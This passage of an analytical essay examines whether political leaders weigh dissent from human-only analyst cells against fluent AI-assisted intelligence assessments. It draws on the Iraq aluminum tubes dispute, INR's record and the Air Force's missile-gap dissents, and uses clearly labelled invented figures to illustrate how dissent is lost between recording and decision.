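# Whether leaders heed human-only dissent against fluent AI-assisted assessments

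## What it means for a leader to heed a dissent

Intelligence agencies have begun to use language models, AI systems that generate text, to help produce the assessments they send to presidents, ministers and commanders. An AI-assisted assessment is a judgment that such a model helped to research, reason out or write. Analysts who rely on the same few models may all miss the same thing. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this algorithmic monoculture and argue that it destroys the variety of thinking that lets people notice what shared models cannot detect. One possible remedy is a human-only cell, a group of analysts who form and write their judgments without AI, so that somebody can still disagree when the AI-assisted work is wrong. But even if the cell is right and puts its view in writing, it will change nothing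 if leaders give its paper no weight.

Suppose a head of government has two days to decide whether a neighbouring state's troop movements are an exercise or the start of an invasion. An AI-assisted assessment arrives on the first morning. It is clearly organised, its sources are in order, and its first line gives the main judgment, that the movements are an exercise. The human-only cell thinks an invasion is coming, but its paper arrives the following evening, after the leader has discussed the first assessment with the cabinet. The paper's prose is uneven and one section is plainly unfinished.

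Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as a delegation in which leaders rely on others to observe the world and interpret what they observe, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles. When two of those delegates submit contradictory assessments, the leader cannot check firsthand which is right, and must choose with little to go on except the assessments themselves and the people who stand behind them.

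### How an estimate reaches a leader

The most formal product in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint judgment on a question. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes the process. The agencies first receive terms of reference, which define the main issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then work through it together, which can take a long time, before the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) consider it. The finished estimate goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. Analysts working under intense pressure produced the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in four weeks.

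Few leaders have time to read a whole estimate. An estimate usually has key judgments, a short statement of the main conclusions, and a busy reader may read only those. The President's Daily Brief is even shorter. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the DNI's office coordinates it from the work of several agencies, and a briefer may present it to the President in person. Whoever shortens a judgment chooses what to leave out. The Congressional Research Service noted that some nuances disappear when the government publishes summaries of estimates. An editor short of space could drop a disagreement among agencies in the same way.

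An agency that disagrees with a National Intelligence Estimate can record its view inside it, as some agencies did in 2002 over the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes. Such a passage is traditionally called a footnote, even when it is a block of ordinary text, and is also commonly called an "alternative view". A CIA description of the process lists the right of any member of the intelligence community to dissent from any or all parts of an estimate. The law is a little weaker. The National Intelligence Council, the body of senior analysts and outside experts responsible for the estimates, must include alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". The estimate's conclusions remain the official position of the Director of National Intelligence, and the dissent appears as a minority view. These provisions cover agencies, so a human-only cell inside an agency would have to persuade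 that agency to adopt its view or have a separate channel.

Leaders may also give little weight to the main text of an estimate. John McLaughlin, then deputy head of the CIA, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters judgments down. Senior intelligence officials who reviewed the Iraq work in 2004 concluded that, with few exceptions, NIEs "have not carried great weight in policy deliberations". Anyone who finds that a leader ignored a dissenting footnote should therefore check whether the leader paid any more attention to the main text.

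### Where AI enters

On April 9, 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. News organisations described the report differently. Politico, in a story reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), called it "autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) used the strongest wording, describing the report as having no human involvement. None of these accounts names the report's subject or readers, so the announcement is evidence of what the CIA can produce, but not of what any leader did with the report.

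Senior readers had already seen machine-made products of a narrower kind. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite imagery, and in June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it was circulating products that no human had worked on. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, each carries a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the President to know when a product was machine-generated so that they could ask further questions.

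For ordinary written analysis, the bigger change is probably the AI "co-worker". Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis expects the CIA to build these tools into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sound analysis. Ellis said that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade, but that the tool "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and humans will make the key decisions.

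That line is hard to maintain in practice. Whoever drafts the key judgments decides what comes first, how firmly the claims are worded and which doubts appear in the part that a hurried leader reads. Editing for clarity and checking against standards also improve the features by which an outsider judges a paper. By definition, a human-only cell has no AI help with any of this. Keeping a human in charge of the decision also does not ensure that a second opinion reaches that person.

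Officials want intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly. President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 that directs the agencies to accelerate adoption responsibly and under rigorous oversight, according to *National Security Memo/NSPM-11* (2026), a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We have to move fast" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

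AI may give the main assessment less of a head start over a human-only one than its drafting speed suggests. According to an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may now receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and still wait hours or days for coordination with other agencies, source validation and managers' approval. In an invented example where AI cuts drafting from ten hours to one, and coordination and approval take forty hours either way, the AI-assisted assessment is ready after 41 hours and the human-only one after 50. The human-only assessment takes about a fifth longer overall, although its drafting takes ten times as long.

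The same essay describes an arrangement that would be much worse for the cell. An ambassador with half an hour before a meeting queries an AI system, gets an updated picture of the threat and tests an assumption against it. According to the essay, elements of this already exist. If leaders come to get their intelligence this way, a group that writes papers has no obvious place to put a dissent.

In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make it harder to sustain deep understanding and restraint about what one claims to know. In Edmondson's account, nobody intends this result. The platforms favor some kinds of analytic work over others, and the harm rarely appears as an immediate error that someone could catch and correct. A slow paper full of qualifications seems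 likely to do badly on such a platform.

Edmondson's essay is about how analysts form judgments, and it argues from professional experience rather than measurement. It seems reasonable to extend the argument to leaders, since a leader who receives quick and legible products every day may come to treat speed and legibility as the mark of competent work. But this extension is a conjecture that needs to be tested with experiments on readers.

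### Five stages between disagreement and decision

People may say that a government ignored a warning when analysts never wrote it down, when an official kept it from the leader, or when the leader read it carefully and thought it wrong. These cases need different remedies, and the last may not be a failure at all, so it helps to separate five stages that a dissent can reach. The table pairs each stage with the evidence that would show a dissent had reached it. The last column follows 100 disagreements using invented odds, in which each of the first four stages succeeds four times in five if the one before it succeeded.

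| Stage | What has happened | What would show it | Left of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The analysts have put their disagreement in writing | A footnote, an alternative view, a memo | 80 |
| Delivered | The dissent, or a fair account of it, has reached the leader | A distribution list, a briefing book | 64 |
| Read | The leader has read it or listened to a briefer present it | Notes in the margin, a briefer's recollection | about 51 |
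| Weighed | The leader has taken it into account | Questions to its authors, a request for more work, a stated reason for rejecting it | about 41 |
| Followed | The leader has adopted its conclusion or changed the decision because of it | A changed order, with the dissent as a reason | depends on the merits |

If 80% of disagreements survive each of four stages, leaders weigh only about 41% of the disagreements that analysts had (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41), even though no single stage looks bad. This calculation does not assume that the stages are independent, because each figure is a share of what survived the previous stage.

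Fixing one stage has a limited effect. If every recorded dissent reached the leader, the share of dissents that leaders weigh would rise from 41% to 51%. Raising it to 80% would require each of the four stages to succeed about 95% of the time. One weak stage can lower the share sharply, to about 20% if leaders read only 40% of the dissents they receive. The real rates surely differ from stage to stage, and the dissents that leaders weigh may not be representative, since the ones analysts hesitate to write down could well be the ones their leaders would least like to read.

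Scholars who study how governments use research have built similar scales. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, used mail survey data on 1,129 Canadian social scientists. Their ladder has six rungs, each building on the one below: the researcher transmits the results; practitioners read and understand them, cite them, and try to adopt them; the results influence a decision; and the results are applied. The main barrier was at the bottom, between transmitting nothing and transmitting something. If the same is true of dissent, a good part of the loss happens before the dissent reaches a leader. The comparison is loose, because university researchers are free to publish whether or not an official wants to listen. The study also relied on the researchers' own reports of what practitioners did with their work.

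The ladder also lacks a place for considered rejection. An official who studies a finding closely and decides against it may get no further than "read and understood", the same stage as an official who reads it and forgets it. That may not matter much for research, but it matters a great deal for dissent, because a leader heeds a dissent by weighing it, whether or not the leader ends up agreeing. Weighing therefore needs a stage of its own.

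How often a leader follows dissent is a poor test of whether the leader heeds it. In another invented case, a human-only cell dissents in 20 disputes and is right in 6. A leader who always follows the cell makes 14 mistakes, and one who never does makes 6. A third leader weighs each dissent on its merits and follows 5 of the 6 good ones and 3 of the 14 bad ones, making 4 mistakes. This leader overrules the cell 12 times and is right to do so in 11. Ranking the leaders by how often they followed the cell would put the first one highest, even though that leader made the most mistakes.

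In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto argue that scholars should measure the impact of a warning of war by more than whether effective preventive action followed. A warning can mix claims about what is happening, why it matters to the recipient and what to do, and a leader might accept the first and reject the last.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, at least some governments appear to have weighed the warning and followed it only in part. Another essay in The Cipher Brief counts the invasion as an example of a "Warning Paradox", in which intelligence officers got the threat right and institutions did not respond with matching urgency. Governments imposed the most consequential sanctions only after Russian forces had crossed the border. But according to the essay, officials were planning sanctions before the invasion, which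 they probably would not have done if they had dismissed the warning.

In principle, a leader can also follow a dissent without weighing it. Someone who distrusts computers might side with the human-only cell because it is human, without considering its reasoning, and would then side with it even when it is wrong.

### Three tendencies in the reader

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe it as deference replacing judgment. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, or more reliable than the alternative.

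Fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text, and it can affect how true the text seems or how competent its author seems. In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) imagine a student who uses generative AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear, well organised and wrong, because it overlooks unreliable cold storage, intermittent electricity and low public trust. A reader who did not know the place would see no sign of these omissions in the writing. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) describes AI as changing how analysts themselves think and decide.

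These tendencies would push the leader with two papers in opposite directions. Automation bias would lead the leader to side with the AI-assisted assessment and discount the cell. Algorithm aversion would make the leader more receptive to the cell, perhaps more than it deserves. Fluency would favour whichever paper reads better, which in the example is the AI-assisted one.

How a leader weighs a dissent may depend heavily on where they believe the main assessment came from. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are both responses to a machine, but an estimate that a co-worker tool drafted may reach the leader under an agency's name, with human officials vouching for it. A leader who thinks of it as the agency's own work has no particular reason to defer to a computer or distrust one, though the fluency of the writing would still influence them. A label like the one on the geospatial agency's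 products would make the machine's role clear, but without evidence on how leaders react to machines, it is hard to say whether that would help the assessment or the dissent.

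## Iraq's aluminum tubes, 2001 to 2003

The dissenters in the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes were right, and they recorded their view in a National Intelligence Estimate. Some of them were the government's leading experts on the question. Neither side used AI, but the case is still relevant to a human-only cell because the dissenters had most of the advantages such a cell could hope for, and surviving documents show how far their view reached.

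US agencies learned early in 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, thought they were for artillery rockets, and INR, the State Department's small intelligence bureau, came to agree. By late 2002 the tubes were the main evidence for the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

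Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from two official inquiries. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) draws on interviews with analysts from all the agencies involved. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), often called the Silberman-Robb report, has a chapter on Iraq titled *Case Study*. The commission also read the articles on Iraq's weapons in the President's Daily Brief, which the White House refused to show the Senate committee.

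### Centrifuge rotors or rocket casings

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. A rotor as wide as the tubes Iraq ordered would have to turn about 90,000 times a minute, so it must be light and strong. The tubes' alloy, 7075-T6 aluminum, is strong enough. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose.

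All the agencies agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes to make rotors, but they disagreed about whether it intended to. The measurements below come from the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee found a similar chart in the October 2002 estimate misleading, partly because the CIA analyst responsible for it had left out the rocket tubes.

| Tube | Length | Inner diameter | Wall | Material |
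|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Tubes Iraq declared in 1996 for rockets | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Beams centrifuge rotor | about 900 mm | 69.85 mm | 3.175 mm | Duraluminum |
| Closest Zippe centrifuge rotor | 332 mm | 74.2 mm | 1 mm | 2000-series aluminum |

In July 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes matched a centrifuge that Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. The inner diameter nearly matched, but the walls were more than three times as thick as in Zippe's design and the tubes more than twice as long. The CIA later cited a different centrifuge to account for the length and wall thickness. Jesse Beams had developed it during the Manhattan Project, and nobody had ever used it to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. At a meeting in September 2002, Energy Department analysts asked which of the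 two centrifuges Iraq was supposedly building. The CIA's centrifuge analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that one could not speculate.

The Energy Department published its doubts on April 11, 2001, one day after the CIA's first paper. The tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and Iraq's buyers were haggling over price with several suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one. The department could not yet name a weapon that the tubes fitted, but by May 9 it had identified an 81-millimetre rocket made at Iraq's Nasser factory. Iraq had bought large numbers of similar tubes for the rocket and still had 66,737 of them in 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, had seen them at the factory.

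Under the centrifuge theory, Iraq would also have had to set aside the better design that German engineers had helped it with before the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Case Study*, it would then have had to build 10,000 to 14,000 inferior machines to get one bomb a year. An Energy Department analyst told the Senate committee's staff that "we should just give them the tubes" if Iraq really meant to make centrifuges this way.

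The CIA's best argument was probably the tolerances, the small deviations from the specified size that a buyer will accept. Iraq had asked for tighter ones than a simple rocket seemed to need. American rocket engineers told the Senate committee's staff that the tubes were "perfectly usable" for rockets, though needlessly precise, and that inexperienced engineers tend to ask for too much precision. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* gives a similar explanation, that unskilled engineers copying a foreign rocket would try to match it as exactly as possible. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the invasion, found that Iraqi managers had demanded quick improvements in accuracy and that the engineers had tightened the specifications to try to achieve them. It also found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets, so the CIA had some reason to find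 the order strange. But the group found no sign of a centrifuge program that used the tubes.

Other arguments that the tubes were meant for centrifuges were weaker. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a similar tube without the tight tolerances. A report that Saddam Hussein was personally following the purchase came from a single foreign source and did not explain why he was interested.

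A non-expert would have had one good reason to side with the CIA. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional ground weapons, judged that the tubes were poor material for rockets. The center was wrong, and its analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. The CIA could have checked by obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. One of its officers suggested this, but in early September 2002 the agency turned the idea down because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The commission considered this "a textbook example" of closing off an investigation too early. It considered the question largely technical and believed that analysts either knew the critical facts or could have found them out.

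### What leaders heard before the estimate

From July 2001 to July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more assessments that discussed the tubes. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, none added anything to the technical argument, and most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies never saw them and could not object. The CIA said it had written these papers for the President, to answer particular questions, or on very narrow subjects.

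The Energy Department kept publishing its own analyses during this period. INR gave a draft paper on the tubes to the staff preparing the October 2002 estimate, but it published nothing on the subject until October 9, eight days after the estimate was complete. Leaders therefore could not have weighed a published INR paper on the tubes before that date.

George Tenet, who headed the CIA and the wider intelligence community, said that he saw the President six mornings a week. He testified that he learned of the dispute only in mid-September 2002, and the Senate committee concluded that until then he could have given the President only the CIA's view. According to the commission's *Case Study*, however, the CIA did tell senior policymakers that agencies disagreed, while stressing that everyone thought the tubes could work in centrifuges. Both accounts may be true, since Tenet may not have noticed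 a disagreement mentioned in the CIA's papers.

The President's Daily Brief put the dissent at a further disadvantage. The WMD Commission found that the Brief's short articles left little room for caveats and that its headlines included none. It also warned that "a daily drumbeat of reports" on one topic looks like confirmation even when every report comes from the same source. In its letter to President Bush, the commission wrote that his prewar briefings had overstated the case that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs. A reader who sees a claim in a dozen papers and the objection in only one will find the claim more familiar. A human-only cell that wrote one paper against a stream of AI-assisted updates would have the same difficulty, even if the updates all drew on the same evidence.

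### Three weeks in September

Bush told the UN General Assembly on September 12, 2002 that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon." By that morning, the official in charge of the National Intelligence Estimate had only just been told to begin it. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had requested the estimate because they wanted a joint judgment before they voted on military action.

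He circulated a draft on September 23 and held a single all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts on September 25. The agency heads approved the final text on October 1. To save time, the staff skipped the usual review by outside experts. One senior official said the experts would only have been "an amen chorus". The staff also took the main text on the tubes from a CIA paper written that month. The dissenters therefore had a few days to answer an argument that their opponents had been developing for a year and a half.

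Several analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the haste had hurt the wording, though many thought their basic judgments would have been the same with more time. The committee did not believe that the lack of time had caused any of the fundamental errors. The haste did affect the dissents, though. INR's objection to a claim about uranium from Africa accidentally ended up in the section on the tubes.

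The estimate gave the dissenters a good deal of space. The key judgments included a sentence in parentheses with the Energy Department's view that the tubes were probably not part of a nuclear program. In a box there, INR explained why it thought the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. The body contained long technical objections from both. An official who read only the key judgments would have learned that the agencies disagreed but missed most of the reasons.

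That official would also have read that "most agencies" took the tubes as compelling evidence of a nuclear program. The Senate committee looked into which agencies these were. Two of them, the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, analysed intelligence of every kind. The others collect intelligence by intercepting communications and studying satellite images, but do not do that sort of analysis. The agencies that did were split two against two, because the Energy Department and INR disagreed with the other two about the tubes.

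### The President's Summary and the public case

Bush's version of the estimate, the one-page President's Summary, included INR's doubts about the nuclear program as a whole. In *Case Study*, the commission, an official inquiry, quoted the summary as saying that INR judged the evidence to show "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort".

Everything else known about that page comes from journalism. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, reported that the summary also named INR and the Energy Department as believing the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. Several senior officials told him that Tenet had handed Bush the page and Bush had read it in Tenet's presence. The White House would not declassify the summary or give it to the congressional committees, so this account depends on Waas's sources.

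Waas's account conflicts with what the administration had said earlier. In July 2003 Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, told reporters that any doubts about the intelligence behind the estimate "were not communicated to the president, to the vice president, or to me." Waas also reported that Rice, Vice President Cheney and dozens of other officials were informed in a memo of January 10, 2003 that INR, the Energy Department and the IAEA all favoured the rocket explanation. If he is right, the dissent reached the president within days of the estimate and many other officials before the war.

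The public learned much less from the unclassified white paper that the CIA released on October 4, 2002 as the public version of the estimate. According to the paper, "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that the "some" included the government's own nuclear experts. The paper also left out INR's alternative view on when Iraq might get a bomb. The officials responsible told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they did not reveal disagreements between agencies in public documents because Iraq might learn which cover story American analysts would find believable. The committee concluded that the omission had given readers an incomplete picture of the debate.

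Three days later, in a speech in Cincinnati, Bush cited the tubes as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and did not mention the disagreement. In the State of the Union address on January 28, 2003, he again spoke of tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production". The phrase was literally defensible, since even the Energy Department agreed that Iraq could make rotors from the tubes, but listeners would naturally take it to mean that Iraq intended to do so.

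Some secret papers also left out the disagreement. In December 2002 the CIA reviewed Iraq's declaration to the UN about its weapons. The review had "U.S. Analysis" in its title and went to the President, but it omitted the views of INR and the Energy Department on the tubes. Their analysts had been at the CIA to read the declaration but had gone home before their colleagues drafted the conclusions. An INR analyst complained by email, and the complaint reached the CIA on December 23. Talking points dated December 30 and based on the review again omitted the dissent.

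When the CIA did tell policymakers about the rocket explanation that winter, it suggested that the explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story, so they learned of the dissent in the same document that gave them the other side's reason to ignore it. The CIA also paid for tests to see whether the tubes could spin fast enough, without asking the Energy Department for help. Its initial report described a tube that had run at 90,000 revolutions a minute for two hours. The corrected version, issued after the invasion, gave 65 minutes. That tube was the only one in 31 tests to reach the speed without apparent deformation. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," the CIA's centrifuge analyst told the Senate committee's staff.

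Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. His own bureau, INR, sent him two memos about drafts of the speech. The longer one listed 38 claims INR considered weak or unsupported, and the drafters removed or changed 28 of them. INR also objected to the passage on the tubes, pointing out that an American rocket, the Mark-66, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances.

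Powell kept the tubes in his speech but told the Council that experts disagreed about them. According to Waas, Rice later said that Powell had decided to "caveat" the point and that he had an intelligence arm "that happened to hold that view". Powell then argued that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, claiming among other things that their tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets, which INR had told him was wrong.

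Powell plainly weighed the dissent, and he followed INR on many of its other objections. Bush probably received the same dissent and read at least the gist, but whether he weighed it is unknown. Waas reports that Bush and Tenet talked at some length about a different summary, on whether Saddam would attack the United States, but does not describe Bush asking anyone about the tubes.

### Why the dissent changed so little

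Bush may have already settled on his policy. Officials had asked the CIA for the white paper in May 2002, after a meeting at the White House and four months before anyone requested the estimate. Work on the public case therefore began before the agencies had formed a joint judgment. Bush also cited the tubes at the UN when work on the estimate had barely begun. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, officials later downplayed the dissents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* recounts Senator Jay Rockefeller's later statement that the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated or contradicted.

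A different charge is that political pressure corrupted the assessments themselves. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sharp change between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Both official inquiries looked for evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons, and found none. Those findings do not rule out that officials ignored intelligence that did not suit them.

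A more charitable explanation is that the President deferred to the majority. A President who cannot judge centrifuge designs has some reason to go with "most agencies", but how much depends on whether the agencies reached their views independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of six agencies gets a question like this right 70% of the time, and that the two answers seem equally likely beforehand. If all six judge independently and split four to two, the majority is about 84% likely to be right. If the four are repeating one analysis and the two another, there are only two independent opinions, and each is equally likely to be right.

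Most of these judgments about the tubes were not independent. The Defense Intelligence Agency adopted the CIA's view after finding its presentation "very compelling". A team of outside contractors endorsed that view one day after receiving documents the CIA had chosen. Among the dissenters, the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) relied openly on the Energy Department. The Army's rocket analysts made their own judgment, but it was wrong. Bush could not have learned any of this by counting the agencies on each side. Agencies that all used the same language model would give a leader the same misleading impression of independent agreement.

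Summarising the dissent removed its reasons. The best evidence for the rocket explanation was that Iraq already had a rocket that used tubes of exactly the same size and alloy. Even the full estimate handled this badly, mentioning tubes of "apparently similar dimensions" in a box devoted to the Army's opposite conclusion. The President's Summary, as Waas quotes it, included only the fact that two agencies disagreed, so a reader could not judge their argument. Powell got the argument in more detail and did more with it, but he was also closer to the people making it, so his case does not show that detail alone made the difference.

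INR's lack of centrifuge expertise only partly explains why its dissent on the tubes went unheeded. INR wrote that it accepted the judgment of the Energy Department's technical experts, so a reader could fairly treat its opinion as borrowed, but that was no reason to discount the experts themselves. Brookings calls the Energy Department the "only consistent bright spot" in the affair.

The Energy Department's judgment of the tubes deserves that praise more than its overall position does. The department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It relied on attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, activity at suspected nuclear sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, which turned out to rest on forged documents. The commission called this position flawed. One former senior intelligence officer told it that the position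 had "made sense politically but not substantively." The department's analyst denied that there was political pressure but conceded that the department had not wanted to come out before the war and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program.

The Energy Department, which had the nuclear expertise, accepted the conclusion that mattered to the President, that Iraq was working toward a bomb. Only one body rejected it, and that body had little nuclear expertise. This probably weakened the dissent more than any editing did. Bush could have believed everything the Energy Department told him about the tubes and still accepted the conclusion. To find out how weak the rest of the evidence was, he or his staff would have had to ask the department what still persuaded it.

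This explanation is compatible with the one about policy, because a President inclined toward war would have had little reason to pursue a disagreement that did not change the main conclusion. The record does not show how Bush would have treated a united dissent from INR and the Energy Department on the whole nuclear question, because they never made one.

Both inquiries reached conclusions close to those of the dissenters. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the information available before the war indicated the tubes were for rockets, and that the intelligence did not support the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It explicitly agreed with INR. The WMD Commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. In *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, Wyden criticised the agencies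 for publishing poor analysis when a better-supported interpretation was available. These criticisms were mainly of the agencies. Congress and the agencies later adopted new rules on how to record dissent, but the rules could not determine what a President does with a dissent after reading it.

### Does INR deserve its reputation?

INR's dissent on the tubes helped make it famous as the small bureau that gets things right when larger agencies do not. Admirers usually mention Vietnam as well. In October 1963 INR used the Pentagon's own statistics to argue that the war was going worse than military leaders claimed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the paper, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk restricted INR by assuring the Defense Department that the State Department would not issue military appraisals without consulting it.

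The more recent example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Journalists have credited INR with expecting much stiffer resistance, partly because its opinion polls showed that Ukrainians were willing to fight. The assessments remain classified, so outsiders cannot check how firmly INR predicted this or whether the prediction changed anyone's decision.

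INR's record on Iraq is less impressive outside the nuclear question. The October 2002 estimate stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, and INR did not dissent. The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of biological agents and no substantial stockpiles of chemical ones. One INR analyst disagreed with the judgment that Iraq was building drones to spread biological agents but did not join the Air Force's written objection, so the estimate did not record his disagreement. He told the Senate committee's staff that his not joining the objection was "probably an example of the speed of the process."

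INR was also partly wrong about the nuclear program. It believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons-related capabilities, while the inspectors concluded that the program had essentially ended in 1991. INR deserves credit for being much less wrong than the other agencies, and for warning in October 2002 that the documents about African uranium looked doubtful. But its judgments on Vietnam, the tubes and Ukraine are famous because they were right, and dissents from correct estimates tend to be forgotten. To judge how much weight an INR dissent deserves, a leader would need a list of all its dissents, including the mistaken ones, and no such list is public.

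## The missile gap and the bin Laden raid: when the dissenters were wrong

Most mistaken dissents are forgotten, but historians still discuss the ones the US Air Force wrote about Soviet missiles. Between December 1959 and September 1961 the Air Force objected to four estimates of how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had or would soon have. It thought the other agencies' numbers were too low, when they were already far too high. In 2011 Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but a group of official sceptics gave President Obama much lower odds of this than the lead analysts did.

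### The Air Force's numbers

The alarm began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. That December the American agencies estimated that the Soviets could deploy up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, as Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. They then cut the figure several times.

The table tracks the forecast for mid-1961. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* gives the conclusions of the December 1959 estimate, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the August 1960 figures. The June 1961 figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures come from another document in the State Department's series, also titled *National Intelligence Estimate*.

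| Date of estimate | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1959 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | no more than a few |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | no separate figure |

According to Garthoff, the real number in 1961 was four.

In December 1959 the Air Force's estimate of how many missiles the Soviets would have in mid-1961 fell within the other agencies' range. The Air Force dissented because it disagreed about what the Soviet leaders wanted. The other agencies thought they wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack, or to strike first if one seemed to be coming. The Air Force thought they wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it, so it estimated 640 missiles for mid-1963, against 350 to 450 in the main estimate.

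Analysts could not settle the argument by counting missiles because nobody had found them. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (1986) that measuring a missile program meant looking at a lot of territory, and that U-2 spy planes could not cover enough of it. Air Force analysts insisted that large numbers of missiles could be in the places no plane had photographed, as Day writes in *Of myths and missiles*. The Army's intelligence chief drew the opposite conclusion in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate*), arguing that much of the evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force's position was very hard to refute because a search that found nothing could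 not rule out missiles in places that had not been searched.

The Army and Navy also dissented, and they were much more accurate. In August 1960 they expected 200 launchers by mid-1963, close to the 209 at which Soviet deployment levelled off between 1963 and 1965. By June 1961 they were also right about the existing force. INR, despite its later reputation, leaned toward the Air Force's view and in June 1961 put the current force at 75 to 125. A President determined to take dissent seriously would have found some dissenters above the main estimate and others below it.

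### Who listened to the Air Force

President Eisenhower heard the Air Force's view and rejected it. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, briefed the National Security Council on the estimate in January 1960. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 430th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that Eisenhower thought it might be a mistake to adopt the Air Force's number. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had told him, "We know you won't start a war," and had been emphatic about ending production of military aircraft. Khrushchev's assurances alone were a weak reason to reject the figure.

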